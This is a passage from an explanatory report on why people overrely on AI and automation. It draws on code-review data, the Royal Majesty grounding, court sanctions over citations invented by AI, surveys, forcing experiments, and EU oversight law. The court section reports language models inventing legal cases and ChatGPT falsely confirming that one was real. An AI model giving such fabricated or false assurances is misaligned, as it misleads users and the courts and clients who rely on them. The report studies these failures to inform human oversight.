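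Every developer worked under the same company-wide goal, so the study cannot show what would have happened to review without that goal. The company also bought AI tools without usage limits and encouraged people to experiment. The researchers regard its productivity gains as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average, and the strain on its reviewers may also be unusual.

### Who submits the unreviewed code

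Public software projects show a similar trend, but they also show that an average can mislead. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyzes code review in the open GitHub repositories of 224 organizations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no detectable sign of AI use, and this rate barely changed after coding agents appeared. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower.

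That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which kept prolific contributors from dominating them. Suppose nine people each submit 10 AI-written changes and colleagues review 80% of them, while a tenth person submits 60 changes and colleagues review half. Of the 150 changes, 72 + 30 = 102 get a review, or 68%. But the average of the ten people's review rates is 77%, and nine of them get as much review as anyone else. A low overall rate can reflect the habits of a few people who submit a lot of code, even if reviewers generally treat AI-written code the same as other code.

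The review rate fell below 30% for code from "fleet operators", the paper's term for contributors whose heavy output suggests many agents working at once. But the rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before the paper's methods detected any AI-written pull requests, so these people already got less review than others. AI could explain at most the further drop of about 20 points, and even that could have other causes, such as a project becoming a one-person effort.

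The 80% figure for code without signs of AI may also include some AI-written code. By the end of the period, the researchers could trace AI use in 17% of pull requests, which they treat as a minimum because developers don't always leave evidence of it. If reviewers can't tell that AI wrote this code either, they can hardly be scrutinizing it less for that reason.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) compares pull requests by how much of the existing code the contributor owns, meaning roughly how much of it they have been responsible for. Outsiders' pull requests take longer to merge when made without AI, as one would expect if maintainers look at them more carefully. But among pull requests made with AI, those from people with little or no ownership are approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. Most pull requests made with AI closed without any explicit review.

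If maintainers review AI-written code less carefully because it looks polished, that would be clear automation bias, because an outsider using AI knows the project no better than an outsider without it. But the outsiders may have used AI mainly for small, safe changes, such as correcting documentation, which need little review whoever makes them. The paper calls for research into which tasks each group takes on. "Closed" can also mean that a maintainer rejected a change without reviewing it, which would be the opposite of overreliance. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would have to compare changes of the same size and kind, or ask maintainers to review identical code with and without a label saying AI wrote it.

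### Approving an agent's steps

People review code after it is written, but coding agents, which run commands and edit files on a user's computer, can also ask for permission before each step. Many let users turn these requests off. As a measure of whether people supervise their agents, a log of permissions has the same weakness as any other acceptance rate.

The calculation used for Dina's checks also applies to reading each command. If one command in 1,000 would do $500 of damage, and reading always reveals the danger, each check saves an average of 50 cents, which pays for up to 30 seconds of a developer's time at $60 an hour. A glance at every command is therefore worthwhile, but a long investigation isn't. If a glance catches only one dangerous command in ten, it saves 5 cents on average and pays for just three seconds.

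Turning off approval requests is therefore not necessarily careless. A developer who lets an agent work for an hour in an isolated copy of the project and then inspects the result may catch more errors than one who approves 200 commands without seeing where they lead. However, while a later inspection can catch a faulty calculation before anyone uses it, it comes too late to stop a command from deleting a customer database, which step-by-step approval might have prevented.

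Records of permissions would be much more informative if they also showed whether users who stop approving an agent's steps spend more time on the finished code, and whether they interrupt the agent when it goes wrong. Users who do neither have removed a check without replacing it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the finished code was also getting less human review, so a developer there who stopped approving an agent's steps could not assume that a colleague would look closely at the result.

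## Accident investigations, court sanctions and surveys

Workplace logs record which recommendations people accepted but rarely why. Accident investigators and judges can ask the people involved and compare their answers with other evidence. Surveys cover ordinary work that does not lead to an investigation.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

At noon on June 9, 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. The following night it ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue totaled about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the accident to a loose cable in its report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

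The cable connecting the ship's GPS receiver to its antenna began to fail within an hour of departure. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its speed and compass heading. These estimates left out the wind and current pushing the ship west. The receiver chirped for one second and displayed the letters "SOL" and "DR" in small type, but it was in the chart room behind the officers' console, and nobody noticed. The autopilot's designers had assumed that a GPS receiver would send only satellite positions, so the autopilot treated the estimates as real positions, and the map on the console showed the ship on course.

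Two safeguards failed because neither checked the GPS against independent information. An alarm was supposed to sound if the GPS position differed from the autopilot's estimate by more than 200 meters, but both now came from the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed for the rest of the voyage. The captain also required officers to plot the ship's position on a chart every hour, but they took the positions from the GPS.

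On the second evening, the chief officer saw an object on the radar where he expected the buoy that marked the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. The object was probably a different buoy, about 17 miles west of the lanes. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it directly, but he told the captain that the ship had passed the entrance buoy.

The second officer took over at 8 p.m. Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which were on Nantucket and not normally visible from the shipping lanes. He acknowledged the reports but did nothing. He did not see the next buoy, but told the captain that he had. He later testified that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that the radar might have missed the buoy. Shortly after 10 p.m. a lookout reported blue and white water ahead. The officer again did nothing, and the ship ran aground at 10:25.

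Several quick checks would have revealed the problem:

| Check | What it required | What it would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the GPS with Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system | Going to the chart room | Two positions many miles apart |
| Read the whole GPS display | Looking at more than the coordinates | That the receiver had lost the satellites |
| Extend the radar's range from 6 to 12 miles | Changing a setting | Nantucket |
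| Display the water depth on the console | Pressing a button | Water much shallower than expected |

The ship also had a depth alarm, but someone had left it at its harbor setting of zero. According to the NTSB, the usual setting of 3 meters might have given the second officer as much as 40 minutes' warning.

The GPS had been reliable for more than three years, so for most of the voyage the officers had little reason to expect a check to find anything. The lights and the missing buoy should have changed that. A walk to the chart room was then plainly worth the effort, and it was not sensible for the officer to skip it. He seems to have explained away the missing buoy because he was sure of the ship's position, much as Jager explained away Killinger's driver's license. Reluctance to make an effort is not a very convincing explanation, because the effort was so small and his own ship was at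 risk. His lie to the captain also suggests that he wanted to avoid an awkward admission.

Opacity contributed to the accident by depriving the officers of a reason to check the GPS, rather than by making its answers harder to check. The officers did not need to understand how GPS works, only to know that it had stopped using satellites, and the console concealed this. Loran-C was still working and was as easy to consult as ever.

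The NTSB named four probable causes: the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge, the cruise line's failure to train them properly, faults in the system's design and in the procedures for using it, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. The second officer had three weeks of on-the-job training but had taken no formal course on the system, although its manufacturer offered one.

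### What an investigation can establish

Investigators can check what people say against physical evidence, which survey researchers usually cannot do. The chief officer testified that he had compared the GPS with Loran-C at 5 p.m. and 6 p.m. and found them about a mile apart. By then the ship had been drifting for more than a day and must have been much farther off course than that. The NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately comparing the two.

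It is harder to judge how obvious the warnings were at the time. The red lights look like an unmistakable warning to anyone who knows that the ship ran aground, but the second officer saw them among the ordinary events of a watch. The letters "SOL" and "DR" had also appeared during earlier, brief GPS faults, and the NTSB suggests that officers may have learned to pay them little attention. The investigators allowed for hindsight at least once, when they considered it reasonable that the second officer had not responded to a fishing boat's attempt to radio a cruise ship in the area. They reasoned that the call conveyed no urgency and gave a position far from where he believed he was.

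The NTSB investigated this voyage because the ship ran aground on a shoal. It would not have investigated if the crew had noticed the lights, checked Loran-C and changed course, so a collection of such reports can't show how often officers ignore warnings. The report also doesn't independently support the theory of automation bias, because the investigators used research by Mosier and Skitka to interpret the officers' actions.

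### Court filings with invented cases

Lawyers cite earlier decisions to support their arguments. When they ask a language model for such decisions, it sometimes invents them, with plausible names and references. A quick search in a legal database usually shows whether a case exists, and it requires no knowledge of how the model works. If people accepted machine answers only because opacity made them hard to check, invented cases should rarely reach a court.

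Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes some in which AI use was only alleged. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), the list had about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year. Vaquill (2026), a software vendor's analysis, reports 2,184 by October 10, 2026, an increase of roughly five a day. Of these, 1,492 were in the United States.

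A judge was apparently among those who failed to check in *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*, on which the Supreme Court of Georgia ruled on May 5, 2026. Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge as users of AI, and counts two invented cases and two misrepresented real ones. The Supreme Court vacated the trial court's order and sent the case back. It also imposed an admonishment, a six-month suspension from appearing before it and 12 hours of legal education, presumably all on the prosecutor.

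Judges who review a lawyer's work are supposed to catch mistakes, but they can't if they rely on similar software or assume the lawyer has already checked. Two weeks earlier, a Quebec court had annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on nonexistent authorities. In both cases, the parties had to deal with the consequences of someone else's failure to check.

The two misrepresented cases in *Payne* are a different kind of error, because the cases are real but don't support the argument. Lawyers have to read the cases to catch this, since a search shows only that they exist.

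### Whether skipping the check saves anything

The penalties are not always severe. Of the 50 most recent decisions on Charlotin's list in early May 2026, 28 involved people representing themselves. Most of them received a warning or an order to explain what had happened, and none had to pay a penalty. They may not have known how to look up a case, or that AI could invent one. Lawyers were involved in 18 of the other decisions, nine of which list a monetary penalty, from $1,000 to $17,200. Some lawyers also had to notify their clients or faced referral to the bar.

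The calculation from the customs example can help show whether checking citations is worth a lawyer's time. If a brief cites 20 cases, each takes two minutes to look up, and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, the whole check costs $200. If the only penalty is a $2,500 fine, checking is worthwhile when the chance of being caught with an invented case is above 200/2,500, or 8%. With a $17,200 penalty, the threshold falls to about 1.2%. A lawyer who trusts the software and considers only a small fine could decide that checking isn't worth it. Including the damage to the client and to the lawyer's reputation would make the check worthwhile at a much lower risk.

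Specialized legal software can still invent material, although it searches a collection of real legal documents before answering, which should reduce the problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for these tools. Three of the 18 lawyers' cases on Charlotin's list name a specialized legal product as the source. Lawyers may feel safer using such a product, but those who trust it completely are showing automation bias.

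### What lawyers say about not checking

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT and submitted a filing with invented cases. He told the court that he hadn't realized ChatGPT could make cases up. He had also asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and the reply was yes. Schwartz made some effort to check, but his check relied on the source it was supposed to test, as the Royal Majesty's position alarm did. He attributed the mistake to misunderstanding the software, which fits the authority explanation better than the miser account.

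That explanation is less plausible in 2026, after three years of publicity about such cases. In *Superb Motors v. Deo*, decided on April 30, 2026, a lawyer blamed two invented cases on viruses and malware on his computer. The court fined him $1,500. In another case that spring, a lawyer didn't respond when the court demanded an explanation.

Explanations given to a judge are poor evidence of motive, because a lawyer facing a penalty has a strong reason to make an excuse rather than admit that checking seemed like too much trouble. A lawyer who faced no penalty was more candid in the survey by Lee and colleagues discussed below. He had noticed that AI makes things up to support whatever the user is arguing, and said that "it takes valuable time to manually verify."

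### Counting failures without counting successes

The number of court decisions doesn't show how often lawyers fail to check AI-generated citations, because nobody knows how many filings contain them. If there had been 100,000 such filings in the United States, 1,492 decisions would mean that about 1.5% of them led to a decision, compared with about 0.015% if there had been 10 million.

The list also omits invented cases that nobody caught, so the true number of failures is higher by an unknown amount. Judges and opposing lawyers now know to look for fakes, so the total could rise even if lawyers were becoming more careful. To estimate a rate, researchers could take a random sample of filings, check every citation and ask the lawyers in confidence whether they had used AI. The sample would also include lawyers who checked their citations, so researchers could compare their workload and knowledge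 of AI with those of lawyers who didn't.

### A survey of knowledge workers

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants described 936 tasks they had done with it, usually three each, and reported thinking critically during 555 of them (59%).

Participants rated their confidence in the AI's ability to do each task on a five-point scale. Each additional point was associated with a drop of 0.69 in the log odds of reporting critical thinking, which means the odds roughly halved. For example, if a person had a 60% chance of reporting critical thinking at one level of confidence, the chance would be about 43% one point higher. Each additional point of confidence in one's own ability to do the task was associated with a rise of about 30% in the odds.

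Lee and colleagues point out that these results don't establish causation. Confidence in AI may lead people to think less critically, as expected from automation bias. But people who examine its answers find more mistakes, which could lower their confidence.

People who described themselves as generally reflective also reported more critical thinking, which fits the miser account. However, both measures are self-reported, so people who like to appear thoughtful could produce the correlation by rating themselves highly on both, without checking anything.

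Participants also explained in their own words why they had not thought critically or had found it difficult. The table lists the main reasons related to checking, how many of the 319 gave each one, and which explanation it fits best.

| Reason | Participants | Explanation it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted or relied on the AI | 83 | Authority of the machine |
| Had difficulty inspecting the answer, for example because they didn't know the subject | 58 | Lack of knowledge |
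| Considered the task trivial | 55 | Little benefit from checking |
| Lacked time | 44 | High cost of checking |
| Did not see it as part of their job | 11 | Shifting responsibility |

Either a cognitive miser or someone deferring rationally could give the third and fourth reasons. One participant, who worked in sales and risked losing his job if he missed a daily quota, said he didn't "have much room to ponder over the result." The most common reason was trust, which is consistent with the experiments in which trust predicted acceptance better than need for cognition did.

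The survey's researchers, most of them at Microsoft Research, interpret the results as suggesting that people evaluate AI output more thoroughly when the stakes are higher. Some participants described doing this. A pharmacist, for example, double-checked a document about her professional development because errors might have led to her suspension. The lawyers on Charlotin's list faced similar risks but didn't check, or didn't check well enough. These findings are compatible, because the list leaves out lawyers who checked successfully, and the survey relies on people's own reports of how careful they were.

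### What people can't report about themselves

The 59% figure covers more than verification, because Lee and colleagues counted a wide range of activities as critical thinking, including setting a goal and rewording a prompt. Of the 319 participants, 114 described comparing an answer with outside sources or their own knowledge, and 23 described checking the sources that the AI cited. Others may have done so without mentioning it. The survey also gave participants examples of critical thinking beforehand, which may have encouraged them to see it in their own work. The survey didn't test whether the AI's answers were right, so it can't measure overreliance.

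Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some participants confused using less effort overall with using less effort to think critically. The sample was also young, with 72% of participants under 35. It included only people who regularly used AI, which excluded anyone who had stopped after finding too many errors.

Reliance on self-reports weakens much of the research on how AI affects thinking. In *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026) identified 584 empirical papers, of which only 21 concerned recent AI tools. They describe those 21 as overwhelmingly based on such reports.

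Asking people how often they verify AI output would not solve the problem, because someone who doesn't notice skipping a check can't report it. People can also sincerely report worthless checks. The officers of the Royal Majesty could truthfully have said that they plotted the ship's position every hour, and Schwartz could truthfully have said that he had asked whether a case was real. A survey would need to ask what people compared the answer with, and researchers would need to confirm some replies against records of the sources people opened.

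## Experiments that try to make people check

People often can't say why they skipped a check, but researchers can learn something about the reason by trying to remove it. A remedy may change people's willingness to think, the effort a check takes, the consequences they face for a mistake, or what they know about the machine's reliability. It may also make people reject more good advice, as Ben did in the first section, so how often people end up with the right answer matters as well as how often they follow wrong advice.

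### Making people think first

Doctors used cognitive forcing before designers of AI systems did. In a "diagnostic time-out", for example, a doctor pauses to reconsider before settling on a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements, with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavor. On a quarter of the questions, it suggested replacing an ingredient that wasn't the main source of carbohydrates.

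The researchers tried three forcing designs. One hid the AI's suggestion until the participant clicked a button. Another made participants answer alone before seeing the suggestion, then let them change their answer. The third made them wait 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. In the comparison conditions, people either saw the suggestion and explanation immediately or worked without AI. The table shows how well participants chose which ingredient to remove.

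| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: followed the AI | – | 64% | 48% |
| All questions: chose the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The three forcing designs reduced overreliance, but recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. The designs did not differ significantly from one another. On a stricter measure that also considered which replacement people chose, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a drop that could be due to chance.

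Forcing did not improve overall accuracy. It added 19 points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong, which alone should have raised the total by almost 5 points, but the total rose by only 1. People must have done about 5 points worse when the AI was right. If they behaved the same way with a more reliable AI, forcing would lower overall accuracy whenever the AI was wrong less than about 21% of the time. At that error rate, the gain (0.21 × 19) roughly equals the loss (0.79 × 5). The 5-point loss is a rough estimate, but it is consistent with other research. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) summarizes studies of forcing as showing that it reduces overreliance but does not increase appropriate reliance.

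Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off between how well a design worked and how much people liked it. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, but their average ratings of trust and willingness to use the system often were not significantly lower. The evidence for the trade-off is mainly a correlation, in which people who liked and trusted the system less did better when it was wrong. Participants gave these ratings after finishing the questions, so some may have disliked the AI because they had caught its mistakes.

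Only people with a high need for cognition clearly disliked forcing, and they also gained most from it. Buçinca and colleagues argue that forcing gives people an opportunity to think, which only those with enough motivation use fully. But the difference in benefit was modest. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who chose the right ingredient from 8% to 29% among people with a high need for cognition, and from 9% to 26% among the rest. The gap was clearer on the stricter measure, where the first group improved from 2% to 11% and the second from 3% to 6%. People with a high need for cognition were also better at the task overall, so they may have gained more because they could come up with better answers of their own.

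When the suggestion appeared immediately, people with a high need for cognition followed 77% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 50% for the others, which contradicts a simple prediction of the miser account. The others were about as likely to choose the right ingredient, so they didn't detect more errors. They made more mistakes of their own, some perhaps by clicking carelessly. People can therefore show little overreliance because they pay too little attention to follow the suggestions.

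Forcing people to think can't help much if they don't know what to look for. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three designs meant to force people to think failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. People can see an ingredient that the AI missed in a picture of a meal, but a patient's file may contain nothing that settles whether a prediction is wrong.

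Answering first can also create a new bias. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, argue that people then interpret the machine's output in light of their own prediction. If they hold on to a wrong first answer, forcing has replaced overreliance with underreliance. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects that these designs still explain only the option the machine chose. Holmberg and colleagues describe an alternative in which the machine presents evidence for and against several options and recommends none.

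### Questions about an AI's plan

Before carrying out a longer task, AI systems often show a plan of the steps they propose to take. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing questions about such plans with 214 people. Each participant reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, such as reorganizing the minutes of a city council meeting. Three of the plans contained a planted flaw (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), which the draft repeated.

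One group had to pick a step and identify an assumption behind it. Another had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the AI's work, and the researchers compared that feedback with the planted flaws.

People who looked for assumptions overrelied least, and people who answered what-if questions overrelied most. Only the difference between these two groups was statistically significant, so no forcing design clearly reduced overreliance compared with the control group. The paper's abstract calls the assumption questions the most effective at reducing overreliance, which readers could easily take to mean that these questions beat the control group.

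The raw and adjusted results for accuracy conflict. In the raw figures, the assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback, though only its lead over the what-if group was statistically significant. The paper reports that after adjustment for differences between people and tasks, this group was the least accurate, with odds of accurate feedback 55% lower than the control group's. The difference between tasks also reverses, with feedback less accurate on flawed plans than on sound ones in the raw figures but more accurate in the adjusted model. Both reversals would make sense if the model's labels for accurate and inaccurate feedback were swapped, in which case the assumptions group was more accurate than the control group. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the experiment is weak evidence about accuracy in either direction.

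The two kinds of question also differed in how much information they gave participants. For the assumption questions, a language model had written possible assumptions for each step, and participants could choose from these or write their own. The what-if questions came from a template. The assumption questions may have worked better because they pointed to something specific in the plan and so gave participants some help with checking it. Participants considered the what-if questions more helpful, so asking users which design they prefer would have favored the one with the most overreliance.

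### Making errors easier to find

Designers can make checking easier instead of pushing people to think harder. In the maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues, highlighting the AI's path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes and, in an exploratory analysis, also improved accuracy there. Lower overreliance didn't guarantee higher accuracy, because each maze had four possible exits and a person who rejected a wrong suggestion could still choose another wrong exit.

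*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments that compared full explanations with partial ones, a form of forcing meant to make people think by leaving some of the work to them. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. An AI suggested a solution with a full explanation, a partial one, or none. The partial explanation reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but the full explanation reduced it more. If unwillingness to think were the main obstacle, the partial explanation should have worked better than the full one. The result suggests that, on tasks like these, making suggestions easier to check reduces overreliance more than making people do more of the work.

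People can find an explanation useful even when it doesn't help them catch errors. *Justified or Just Convincing?* distinguishes an explanation's simulatability, which is how well it helps people predict what a model will do, from its verifiability, which is how well it helps them judge whether an answer is right. Showing people the weights of the New York apartment formula, for example, improved simulatability but not verifiability.

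*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which participants saw a claim, a model's verdict and how certain the model was. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the model's uncertainty, and everyone could click to reveal two passages of evidence. Participants found explanations especially useful when the model was right or highly certain. Those ratings are weak evidence that explanations protect people from errors, because to do that an explanation has to expose the model's mistakes.

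Showing evidence doesn't always make an answer easy to check, either. *VArify* (2026), which presents a tool for checking a language model's answers about food science, notes that explanations and citations can leave users with a lot of source material to review. It also cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which even experts on knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts) put too much trust in wrong answers that came with helpful-looking diagrams. A diagram that looks equally convincing beside right and wrong answers doesn't help users tell them apart, whereas a maze path that goes through a wall is visibly wrong.

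### Raising the stakes

Higher pay for correct maze answers also reduced overreliance in Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiments. Each participant worked at both the low and the high rate, so a fixed trait such as laziness or general trust in machines cannot explain the difference. The highlighted path still reduced overreliance when people earned these bonuses, which suggests that motivation and easier checking both help.

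The researchers tested overreliance, so the result doesn't establish that people also solved more mazes. Pay combined with feedback did raise accuracy in Shaw and Nave's experiment, but it rose at least as much for people without a chatbot. Incentives may improve work in general without making people better at supervising a machine.

Accountability, or having to answer to someone for one's decisions, may matter more to people than a few cents. In a cockpit-simulator experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick held some students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions, and these students showed less automation bias. The miser account and the idea that people want to shift responsibility both predict this result, so an experiment to separate them would also have to vary the effort of checking.

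### Telling people how reliable the machine is

Training and warnings can teach people that a machine makes mistakes, but usually not which of its answers are wrong. In another of the cockpit-simulator experiments, training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A trained student knows to double-check a suspicious directive, but when the machine misses an event, she has no directive to check. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review concluded that training and instructions could not prevent automation bias.

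Practice with a fallible machine has similar limits. In the maze experiments, participants first practiced with the AI, learned immediately whether each answer was right, and encountered at least one of its mistakes. Many still followed its wrong suggestions in the later test. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, feedback helped people distrust a chatbot that kept failing, but it made them more likely to be misled by the first mistake of a chatbot that had always been right before.

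A confidence display can show people which answers to doubt. One of Buçinca and colleagues' comparison designs added a sentence stating the AI's confidence whenever the AI was uncertain. People who saw this sentence did not perform significantly differently from people who saw only the suggestion and explanation. The sentence may have had an effect too small for the experiment to detect. Such a display can help only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong.

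Wording may matter too. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which first-person expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure", reduced overreliance when people looked up information. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist at the Catholic University of Milan, told Communications of the ACM in *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* that interfaces should signal reliability much as people convey doubt to each other.

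### A machine that sometimes gives no advice

A machine can also abstain from giving advice in some cases. Wolczynski and colleagues tested how people react to this in a preregistered experiment with 455 participants, who made eight decisions about matters such as credit cards and retirement savings. For each decision, they chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. For one group, the AI always gave advice. For the other, it displayed "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions. The researchers told this second group that the AI gave advice when it judged that its input would be beneficial, but they had actually chosen the two decisions at random.

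On the last two decisions, both groups received advice every time. The table shows how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

| | AI had always advised | AI had sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skills highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The drop in the second row could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups' reactions was statistically significant. The self-rated experts were about a quarter of the sample, so the two changes almost cancel out: (115 × 15.1 − 340 × 5.3) / 455 is about −0.1 percentage points. Someone who saw only the average would have concluded that abstention made no difference.

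The experiment doesn't test overreliance, because the advice was always good. Each question had two good options, and the AI recommended one of them even to people who had already chosen the other. Greater acceptance among the experts therefore meant either less underreliance or more harmless switches between the two good options. An exploratory analysis suggests that abstention also had a more positive effect on the experts' final answers than on everyone else's.

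Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the experts' reaction to mental effort. Experts whose AI sometimes abstained rated the burden at 2.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6 for other experts, while non-experts reported 2.8 whether or not the AI abstained. But in their statistical model, the lower burden accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point difference in experts' acceptance. Participants also rated the burden after finishing, so those who had accepted more advice may have remembered the task as easier.

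Real systems would abstain in uncertain cases, which should make their remaining advice more reliable. Suppose Dina's customs program gets 5 codes in 100 wrong. It then stops giving codes for 5 of every 100 shipments, including 3 it would have got wrong. Only 2 of the other 95 codes are now wrong, so checking them is no longer worth $3 each. If she classifies the 5 shipments by hand at $20 each and accepts the rest, her average cost per shipment falls from $4.80 to $3, although 2 wrong codes get through instead of 1. Abstention can therefore lower her costs while leading her to accept every code the program still recommends.

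### Whether the effects last

Buçinca, Vasconcelos, Ghosh and Wolczynski, each working with colleagues, observed people in a single session of about 15 minutes to an hour, so their experiments can't show whether a remedy still works after months of use. People who have to wait 30 seconds for every suggestion may think during the first few waits but read email during later ones. People who must click to see the advice may soon click without looking at the case.

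Attitudes can change even within a session. In Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment, one AI always gave advice and another sometimes abstained. Among self-rated experts whose first answer was wrong, acceptance of the first AI's advice fell from 57% early in the experiment to 41% later, though the advice remained good. The decline was only marginally significant. Acceptance of the second AI's advice went from 61% to 67%. If people tire of evaluating advice this quickly, they may tire of forcing questions too.

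Users can also stop using a system that annoys them. Riva expects professionals in medicine or law to tolerate interruptions better than consumers, who he says usually abandon systems that demand mental effort. Buçinca and colleagues suggest forcing people to think only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. That would also reduce the harm from doubting good advice, but it requires a way to predict those cases.

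### What the remedies reveal about the causes

The maze experiments and the advantage of full over partial explanations fit the miser account best, although someone who defers rationally would respond the same way.

On the questions that the AI got wrong, people in the forcing designs combined were 22 points less accurate than those without AI, and the answer-first design did not do significantly better than the other two. This suggests that people accept wrong recommendations partly because they defer to the machine's authority. If avoiding effort were the only cause, having people answer first should have prevented nearly all of the harm to those who could do the task alone.

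Showing people the machine's confidence had no clear effect in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, which is weak evidence against both explanations. A confidence score takes almost no effort to read, so a cognitive miser should use it to decide which answers to check. Someone who accepts advice because of the machine's authority should also hesitate when the score is low.

The abstention results fit the miser account if confident users, like the Zara managers, find it easiest to ignore the machine. Demanding their attention less often may then make them more willing to listen. Less confident users accepted most of the advice in both conditions, probably because they doubted their own answers. This looks more like a response to lack of knowledge than a reluctance to think.

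The comparison of questions about AI plans is the hardest result to explain by the amount of effort alone. Ghosh and colleagues found no significant difference in mental load between the groups, yet people who looked for hidden assumptions missed fewer flaws than people who imagined a step going wrong. Both groups had to think about the plan, but a person can imagine what would happen if a step failed without asking whether the step belonged there.

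## What the evidence implies for human oversight of AI

Many laws let organizations use AI for serious decisions as long as a person oversees it. None of the remedies described above made people reliable at catching a machine's errors, so the protection such a law provides depends on what it requires and how many errors an ordinary overseer is likely to catch.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education, migration control and access to essential services. Providers, roughly the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output.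 They must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. A sergeant who approves an arrest over the phone, as in Reno, would be very unlikely to count as the second verifier. But EU or national law can exempt the police and border authorities on the grounds that two checks would be disproportionate.

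No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. An amending law of July 8, 2026, which took effect on July 27 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Stand-alone systems now have until December 2, 2027 to comply, and AI embedded in regulated products has until August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The original deadlines were August 2026 for stand-alone systems and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2026), August 2027 for embedded AI.

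Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, already gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists express consent, necessity for a contract, and authorization by law as the exceptions. Even when an exception applies, people need safeguards such as the right to have a human intervene.

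A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the machine recommends. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a related problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, a German agency, scored how likely people were to repay their debts, but a bank decided on the loan. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, and noted that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". Otherwise, as Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court, there would be a risk of circumventing Article 22, because the score could be treated as mere preparation.

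The ruling concerns a score that one company passes to another, so it doesn't settle when a reviewer inside a single organization counts as making the decision. British law has a more general test. Under the UK GDPR, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement".

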